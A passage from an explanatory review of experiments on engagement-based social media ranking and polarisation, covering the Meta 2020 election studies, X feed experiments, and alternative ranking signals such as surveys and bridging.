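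The experiment changed the reward for engagement and the degree of personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation mattered more. Separate lists for each side would favour partisan articles even if likes had no weight, because people click on articles they agree with. The experiment also ran each version only three times per topic and required participants to pick an article, whereas a real user can scroll past all ten.

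The loop also depends on how precisely a platform personalises feeds. Real systems rely on the behaviour of similar users, so a moderate conservative may get posts that more extreme conservatives liked. If a platform could predict each person's reactions perfectly, extreme users' likes would affect only their own feeds. Better predictions could protect moderate users from the loop, while giving extreme users more of what they respond to.

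### Subscriptions and outside links on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have long argued that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" to increasingly extreme videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues looked for such cases among 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record their viewing in the second half of 2020 (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2022). The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

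Few people watched either kind. Only 6% of participants saw any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those videos. About 55% of views of an extremist channel came from subscribers to that channel, and 85% came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Around half of views of extremist and alternative videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as another social network, compared with about 41% of views of ordinary channels.

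Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit hole only when a viewer followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound, and even 3% of a very large audience is many people. Recommendations also helped keep existing viewers watching alternative channels, since nearly half of those shown beside an alternative channel's video led to other alternative channels.

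The study is good evidence against the idea that a recommender system inevitably pushes ordinary viewers towards extremism. It is weaker evidence for engagement as an objective, because YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos. The company claimed this halved the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations. If so, the low numbers in 2020 may partly reflect a decision to override engagement. Some viewers may also have subscribed to extreme channels before 2019 because YouTube had recommended them, and in the 2020 data they would look like people who had found the channels on their own.

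## Whether engagement ranking polarises its users

Experiments on whether feed ranking changes what users think or feel about politics appear to conflict. Three large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. One on X found that the algorithm changed people's opinions, and another found that hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party.

The word "polarisation" covers several outcomes, which causes part of the confusion. Affective polarisation is about how people feel towards the parties, and researchers often measure it by asking them to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Issue opinions are views on questions such as immigration or the war in Ukraine, and partisanship is the party a person identifies with. These can change independently. For example, someone may come to dislike the other party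 more without changing their views on policy.

In the 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment, the effect on polarisation depended on the measure. Leaving Facebook lowered an overall index of political polarisation but did not significantly change people's feelings towards the parties. The component of the index that changed most was how much more often people had seen news that helped them understand their own party than news that helped them understand the other one.

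### Three experiments with Meta

In 2020 academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on consenting users around the US presidential election. Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a release from Princeton's school of public affairs. The experiments lasted from late September to late December.

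| Change to the feed | Sample | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users | More political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 Facebook users | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
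| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | Like-minded share of the feed down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No significant change |

In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 SD. Only the first compared the platforms' ranking with an alternative. The other two removed or reduced one kind of content in a feed that Facebook still ranked.

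People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. Their feeds also changed in several ways at once, which Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton and a lead author of the first two studies, described to Grossmann (2023) in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The share of content from untrustworthy sources almost doubled, from less than 3%. The share of political news also grew, so Facebook's ranking was demoting politics at the time, or at least not promoting it.

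The chronological feed had a smaller share of content from like-minded sources, but *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points to the study's supplementary material, where ranking reduced exposure to political content from those sources. The first finding alone might suggest that ranking puts people in an echo chamber, but both can be true because most posts from like-minded friends are not about politics. A Facebook user who switched to the chronological feed saw fewer insults, more politics and more of their own side's politics. These changes could easily affect attitudes in opposite directions, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that each of them was harmless.

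Facebook's own researchers had found that misinformation was far more common in reshared posts than in others, and the experiment found that removing reshares reduced untrustworthy content. But removing them also unexpectedly made people worse at identifying which events had really happened in the past week. Guess explained that most of the political news in Facebook feeds came from reshares, and that more of it came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

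The third experiment tested whether people become polarised because they mostly hear from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common this was among all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

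For the treated group, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from like-minded sources, including posts about babies and football. Views of posts from these sources fell from 143 to 92 a day. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources on the other side did. People in the treated group were more likely than those in the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, which suggests that they still preferred such posts.

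Cutting like-minded posts by a third did not significantly change any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on any of them, and could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. They also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people who had seen unusually large amounts of like-minded content, and none was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that such a cut would not make people less polarised within a few months.

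### Facebook's emergency settings

The control groups in these experiments used Facebook's ranking at the time, which was not its usual one around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking, intended to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed study, printed their criticism as a letter on September 26, 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*).

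The original study reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using separate Meta data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

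A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59, a gap of 41%. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them on or after election day. If the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have had about 68 untrustworthy posts without them, a gap of 32%.

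This correction could be quite inaccurate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The criticism also affects the results on attitudes. For more than half of the experiment, the control group used a feed that Meta had made safer than usual. If the ordinary ranking does polarise people, comparing a chronological feed with this safer version could have missed it. The other two experiments have a related problem, because in both, the treated and control groups used the ranked feed while the emergency settings were in force.

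The original authors replied that their results were relative to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News. They stood by their conclusions and said they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been open about the emergency measures. The authors' defence is fair, but in making it they also accept that the results can't be assumed to apply to Facebook's feed in an ordinary month.

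Bagchi and colleagues also made the more general point that a company that knows outsiders are studying its feed could improve the feed while they do so. The researchers who studied Meta's feed had registered their plans in advance, so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Meta did not have to do the same for its algorithm, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did.

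### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments switched off ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues also studied the effect of switching it on, because about a quarter of their 4,965 X users had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. After about seven weeks on their assigned feeds in the summer of 2023, participants answered questions about their policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

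People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm ended up more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was 0.12 SD on an index combining all the questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, and the published figures imply that it is unlikely to have made people more liberal by more than about 0.03 SD. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or partisanship.

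The answers to individual questions show the pattern more concretely.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 38% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Held an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |

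Within seven weeks, people who started using the algorithm were giving much the same answers as people who had used it all along, while people who stopped using it hardly changed their answers. The similarity is only suggestive, because the people in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from the people in the last two before the experiment began.

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues looked at which posts the algorithm promoted and whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones about 3% more likely. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, while people who switched it off did not significantly change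 whom they followed.

Someone who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows them keeps seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off, because the chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation showed how past favouritism can affect a chronological baseline without being noticed, and these users' feeds appear to be a real case of it.

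This explanation would also account for the result of Meta's chronological experiment. If years of ranking have already shaped people's choice of friends, Pages and groups, showing posts from those same sources in chronological order will not undo that influence. Switching ranking off may therefore leave attitudes unchanged, even if introducing it had a large effect on them.

The evidence is weakest on whether following new accounts changed people's opinions, because the researchers randomised which feed people used, not which accounts they followed. Posts in the algorithmic feed may instead have changed people's views first, leading them to follow accounts that agreed with them. The data on accounts also cover only the 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames, of whom 556 had started on the chronological feed.

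The main result also has a narrow basis. It compares 580 people who switched to the algorithm with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed, all of whom had earlier rejected X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, and more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who reject the default may differ in ways that the surveys did not record. The effect also appeared to be concentrated among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this.

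The experiment also cannot show whether the conservative tilt came from optimising engagement. Switching to the "For You" feed exposed people to everything X did to select posts, including any preferences of its owner, Elon Musk. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect if X ranked by engagement. A formula that ignored politics could have promoted conservative posts because they drew more replies and likes, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a deliberate boost. Such a formula could also explain why right-wing parties gained reach in Huszár and colleagues' 2020 data. Those gains came before Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to fully explain the tilt.

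### Moving hostile posts up or down

An experiment can avoid some of this ambiguity by changing only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with political hostility on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, which reordered the posts before they appeared.

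A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the reranking began.

The study lasted ten days, and the researchers changed the feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group and reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in X's order.

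| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

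The changes in anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. Most participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the survey after the experiment, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for fewer hostile posts and from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees for more. Either result alone could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for both together, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and the questions inside the feed gave similar results.

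The two effects are almost the same size, even though the experiments changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile. The first experiment removed about 15 of these and the second added about 4. If every hostile post had the same effect, removing 15 should have changed feelings almost four times as much as adding 4. Perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect, or perhaps the added posts were unusually striking because they came from outside the person's own feed. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ by a factor of four.

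Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1-degree effect to about three years of the national rise in affective polarisation. This conveys the scale, but the national rise lasted, while they measured their effect only one day after the treatment ended. They also measured only feelings towards the other party, whereas affective polarisation can be defined as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. And they excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, so the average effect on X users would probably be smaller.

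The link to engagement ranking is indirect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so a system that maximises engagement would probably show more politics and more hostility with it. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, so for these users, ranking by engagement would probably not have favoured hostile political posts over calm ones.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group. People shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in theirs. These differences could be due to chance in samples this small, but if they were real, a platform that ranks by engagement would not consider them minor.

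### How the results fit together

A few weeks without ranking apparently does not make long-time users feel warmer towards the other party. A large change in how much partisan hostility people see probably changes their feelings a little, at least for a few days. These conclusions are compatible partly because the experiments changed people's feeds by very different amounts.

Nyhan and colleagues removed about 50 like-minded posts a day from each treated person's feed, but this reduced uncivil posts by only about 1.2 a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day. The studies used different definitions, but the second probably changed exposure to hostility about ten times as much. Political content made up only 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so there was also much less of it to change. Facebook supplies only part of what people hear about politics, and Guess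 notes that Americans still spend far more time watching television than using social media.

The size of the change to the feed may also explain why affective polarisation changed in one experiment on X but not in the other. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts changed feelings about the parties within a week. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, X's algorithm raised the political share of the feed only from about 47% to 50%. This small difference is a likelier reason for the result than the one Gauthier and colleagues suggest, that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change much over a short period. It may still have been enough to shift opinions on the war in Ukraine, about which many people have weaker convictions than they do about the opposing party.

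People who switched to a chronological feed saw more political content on Facebook in late 2020 but less on X in 2023, so averaging the two results to find the effect of "the algorithm" would make little sense.

The Meta experiments rule out a quick reversal of polarisation, but at three months they were too short to detect a slow build-up, even if ranking were entirely to blame for it. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 SD a year. Suppose, implausibly, that ranked feeds caused all of the current growth and that switching to a chronological feed stopped it at once. After three months, the treated group would be about 0.007 SD below the control group, which is about a third of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues' experiment was designed to detect.

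An experiment on scattered individuals also misses whatever passes between people. Suppose that a ranked feed directly makes each user 0.02 SD more hostile to the other party, and that people also absorb half of any change in the average hostility of their friends. If researchers change the feed of one person in a thousand, that person's friends stay as they were and the experiment measures 0.02. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the total effect x has to satisfy

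x = 0.02 + 0.5x

which gives 0.04, twice the measured effect. If people absorbed nine-tenths of the change, the total would be 0.2, ten times the measured effect. None of the experiments estimates how much people absorb. It could even be less than nothing, if some people react to angrier friends by becoming more conciliatory.

Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta study of chronological feeds also does not cover "general equilibrium" effects, such as ranking changing what people post. The Polish party's turn to negative posts would be an example, if Facebook's 2018 formula caused it.

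These effects are hard to measure, but that is no reason to assume they are large. Affective polarisation in the United States was rising decades before ranked feeds existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan hostility. Ranked feeds therefore can't have started the rise, though they could have added to it since they were introduced.

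A platform could capture more of the total effect by changing the feed for everyone in randomly chosen towns and leaving it alone in the others. Most people's friends would then have the same type of feed as they do, and local newspapers and politicians would have a reason to adapt. National parties and publishers would still write for both sets of towns, so even this design would miss part of the effect.

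## Ranking by something other than engagement

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), a working group of academics and people with industry experience, argue in *Better Feeds* that a company can keep a personalised feed, and even some kinds of engagement, while ranking for what users value in the long term. They call the choice between ranking by engagement and a chronological feed a false one. A company can instead add non-engagement signals to the score, which are information that is not a by-product of use, such as survey answers and quality ratings.

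### Adding other signals to the score

The weighted sum that orders most feeds has room for more terms:

score = engagement terms + (weight × predicted survey answer) + (weight × quality rating) − (weight × chance that the user asks to see less)

In the example at the start, with a comment worth 30 likes, the argument scored 0.63 and the photograph 0.40. Suppose the platform also predicts a 50% chance that the user would say in a survey that the photograph was worth their time, and a 30% chance for the argument. If a "yes" counts as much as one like, the argument still ranks first, by 0.93 to 0.90. If it counts as much as two likes, the photograph ranks first, by 1.40 to 1.23. So a company can truthfully say it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change the order of many posts.

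Only a small random sample of users sees a survey about any given post. The company trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have answered, just as it predicts likes. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that these predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. Even predictions this weak can improve ranking. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top-ranked of 1,000 posts would be about 0.65 standard deviations better than average on the survey.

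The question also has to separate good posts from tolerable ones. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and people tend to give posts a 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers, but platforms that send staff to a workshop on the subject are probably not typical. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* found the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

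A post's quality rating is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or a simple rule. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". According to Social Media Today, Pinterest says it uses such signals because optimising purely for engagement can bring up clickbait or even harmful material. Pinterest's chief executive compares such material to a car crash that people can't look away from.

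User controls, such as buttons to mute an account or see less of something, let people say most directly what they want. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users use any control other than following accounts. Default settings have a much larger effect. Internal Meta research, made public in a court case, found that 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

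A model can still learn from the few users who use controls. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to help predict which posts other people would dislike, and lowered those posts in the ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

Language models could make several of these signals easier to obtain. They can rate a post before anyone has reacted to it, and some of the workshop's participants expected them to do some of the work of human raters. They might also let users describe the feed they want in their own words, though people who rarely use feedback buttons may be reluctant to write a description.

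### What the platforms have learned

Cunningham and colleagues' workshop paper (journal version 2025) is the most detailed of these sources on how such signals perform in practice. It also reports how much less time users spend on platforms without engagement ranking. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed, they were spending 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

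However, other ranking methods can be better than engagement ranking at retaining users. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms for quality, which showed them more clickbait and more pages built to carry ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

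The evidence on surveys is more limited. Several platforms said that at least one of their predicted survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. There is better evidence that surveys change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

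Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents or from company staff describing unpublished work, so outsiders can't check how many similar tests failed. The direction of the results is still plausible, because the companies had a commercial reason to find out whether ranking by quality was profitable.

Ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on people's broader attitudes. Effects on wellbeing or polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. For example, after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, it surveyed 100,000 people and compared users who had the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing, although improving wellbeing was the public reason for the change. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

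Narrower goals are easier to reach. One platform said it could reduce the unwanted contact teenagers get from strangers but found it very hard to raise their general wellbeing. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on wellbeing. YouTube has described a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content. Such a change could matter a great deal to those users while hardly affecting the average across all users.

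### Bridging

Bridging means ranking content higher when people on both sides of a divide are likely to value it. One simple version scores each post by its approval rate on the side that likes it less.

| | Liked by side A | Liked by side B | Average if the sides are equal | Average if 80% of users are on side A | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
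| Post Q | 95% | 5% | 50% | 77% | 5% |

Bridging puts P first for everybody. A personalised feed shows Q first to people on side A, because they have a 95% chance of liking it and only a 60% chance of liking P. A feed that ranks by average popularity puts P first if the two sides are equal in size, but Q first if most users belong to side A.

A drawback of the rule is that a third post liked by 90% of side A and 55% of side B would rank below P, although more people on the platform like it. A company can reduce this effect by making the bridging score one term in the weighted sum instead of the whole formula. For a reader on side A, if a like has a weight of 1, P ranks above Q once the bridging term's weight exceeds about 0.64.

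Platforms have made limited use of the idea. X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts, favours notes found helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

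### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest independent test of alternatives to engagement-based ranking, and it found no effect on wellbeing. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose new rankings, chose three after a panel of judges assessed the proposals, and added two of their own.

Those two algorithms used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. "Uprank Bridging" moved posts and comments up according to their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for nine faults, including insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.

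Diverse Approval was the competition entry closest to the formula above. It replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, giving priority to posts that defied expectations about a party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, which made up to 15% of what a person saw.

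The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. As in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a browser extension sent people's feeds through a server that altered them. The control group's feeds also went through the server, which left them unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. The final sample was 9,386 desktop users, including 2,729 in the control group. By the last survey, in January, most treated users had had a new ranking for three to four months.

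Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five rankings. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences. The rankings had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

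The rankings differed, though the experiment was too small to determine reliably which was best. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that would be statistically significant on its own.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on the three sites (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
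| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |

Add News was meant to make people better informed. It did not, but it had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, while Diverse Approval, the most literal form of bridging, had the smallest.

### Whether less polarisation costs engagement

Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content can improve some social outcomes without necessarily conflicting with a business built on engagement. The word "necessarily" makes this easy to accept, but it is less clear whether a platform could expect to improve those outcomes without hurting its business.

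The effect on polarisation is small and imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.05 SD, and the 1.5-degree change on the thermometer would not be statistically significant by itself. About half of the estimated change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but the 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other side.

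Small effects can still matter when they apply to millions of people for years. Conversations, quizzes and other one-off methods of reducing polarisation change thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees, but there is serious doubt about how long their effects last. A platform can leave a ranking switched on. The researchers also expect a larger effect if a platform ran the ranking itself. This is reasonable to expect because the ranking would then reach phones, but their other reason, that it would encourage writers to adapt, is speculative.

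The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance but did not adjust the results for the number of outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.5% instead of 5%. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.2% for the decline in reported experience, which would meet this threshold, and about 2% for the fall in polarisation, which would not. This correction is strict, and it may be unfair to treat polarisation as one outcome among ten when four of the five rankings aimed at it. Even so, the evidence that these rankings made the platforms a little worse to use is at least as strong as the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

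Averaging the five rankings made the experiment more sensitive, and the team says it planned this in advance. The average shows whether changes of this general kind work, but a platform would launch only one ranking. All five estimates for polarisation were negative, but this isn't very reassuring because they all use the same control group. If that group happened to become more polarised by chance, every ranking would seem to reduce polarisation.

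The pooled figures for time seem to reflect little beyond the two Jigsaw-based rankings. On all three sites, they match the results for those two rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes. This is probably because the method compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment. The control group was counted as starting in early September, with the two Jigsaw-based rankings. The other three rankings began in October, so people assigned to them had hardly anyone to be compared with. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise on X of 0.13 minutes, rather than the pooled 0.32. Diverse Approval lowered time on X by 0.51 minutes, or about 17%.

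Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the published changes are not small in proportion either. Time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. In *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered before the experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) chose total time across all three platforms as the measure. That total fell by 0.19 minutes, or 2%, with a plausible range from a loss of nearly 5% to no loss. The number of likes, shares and other recorded actions did not change significantly overall. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its summary for general readers, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know why time on X rose.

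Dropout makes the results somewhat less certain. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and a little over half kept it for the week required to be included. The team had planned for up to 12,000 people to complete the final survey, and 3,739 did. People in the treated and control groups answered the later surveys at almost the same rate, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have stayed in each group. If an experimental ranking drove away the angriest users and the ordinary feed drove away the most easily bored, the response rates could match and the comparison would still be biased.

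Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for part of the experiment, and its staff built the classifiers behind two of the rankings and are among the paper's authors. Google would benefit from evidence that its tools work and that a better feed needn't hurt an advertising business. But the experiment had several other funders, the team had registered its outcomes in advance, and the ranking with the largest estimated effect on polarisation did not use Jigsaw's classifiers.

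Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the ranking that best supports the paper's title. It reduced polarisation, did not significantly worsen people's experience, and left total time roughly unchanged. However, the estimate for time is compatible with anything from a 4% loss to a gain of about 3%, and this is the best of five results, picked out afterwards. A platform would have good reason to test this ranking on its own users, but it is too early to assume that they would spend as much time there as before.

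### Why a platform may keep engagement anyway

If better signals raise retention, a profit-seeking company should want them. Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that executives care most about long-run retention and would give up much engagement to get it. They would even accept fewer daily users in the short term if someone could show with confidence that doing so would bring more later.

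This is hard to show with confidence. Facebook's quality terms seem to have helped only in the long run, so they would probably have looked like a mistake in a two-week launch test. The team running such a test may also have little reason to wait, because individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, as Cunningham notes in the same essay. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's numbers takes a risk by launching something whose benefits may come after they have changed jobs.

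Advertising strengthens platforms' preference for engagement, partly because more time on the platform also produces more data for targeting advertisements, as Moehring and colleagues point out. They propose that platforms keep some users off new features for at least 12 months, publish the results, and disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams. This would help with benefits that arrive late, but less with benefits that go to somebody else.

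Suppose a new ranking costs a platform $10 million a year in advertising revenue, brings back $4 million through better retention, and improves public life in a way worth $50 million. The change would be good for society overall, but the platform would lose $6 million. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that keeps the old ranking gets some of the time users no longer spend on the platform, and the rival's users benefit from the calmer politics even though the rival gave up no revenue. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, people spent more time on other sites.

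Companies could at least measure these social effects. Detecting a change of 0.027 SD in polarisation takes a survey of about 43,000 people, fewer than half as many as Facebook asked about its 2018 change. But a measure won't influence a launch unless someone is responsible for it. According to Stepanov, Facebook's rule in 2020 was that a change to reduce misinformation must not reduce MSI much. Nobody seems to have had a rule that a change to increase MSI must not increase misinformation much.

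In Lawfare, a group of people with long experience inside the companies argue that this picture is too cynical. They say that a company that wants its platform to last has to consider the platform's health more broadly, and that ranking systems use many signals. The quality terms at Facebook and YouTube support their argument, but those terms mostly dealt with things that eventually annoy users, such as clickbait. A user who enjoys despising the other party may never become annoyed, and long-run retention gives the company no reason to intervene.

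### Gaming the new signals

Every signal in this section is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Users already exploit controls by reporting or blocking an opponent's posts to reduce their reach. Platforms respond by limiting how much such reports count, or by giving more weight to users whose past reports were accurate.

Classifiers have their own weaknesses. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to reward nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If they had kept it and a platform had adopted their ranking, writers could have risen in the feed by padding their comments. They also dropped a profanity classifier because it marked down too many constructive posts. This careful team caught both mistakes before anyone had tried to exploit them. The language model that judged what Republicans and Democrats would value was not systematically validated, so Diverse Approval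 may have tested the model's guesses about bridging more than bridging itself.

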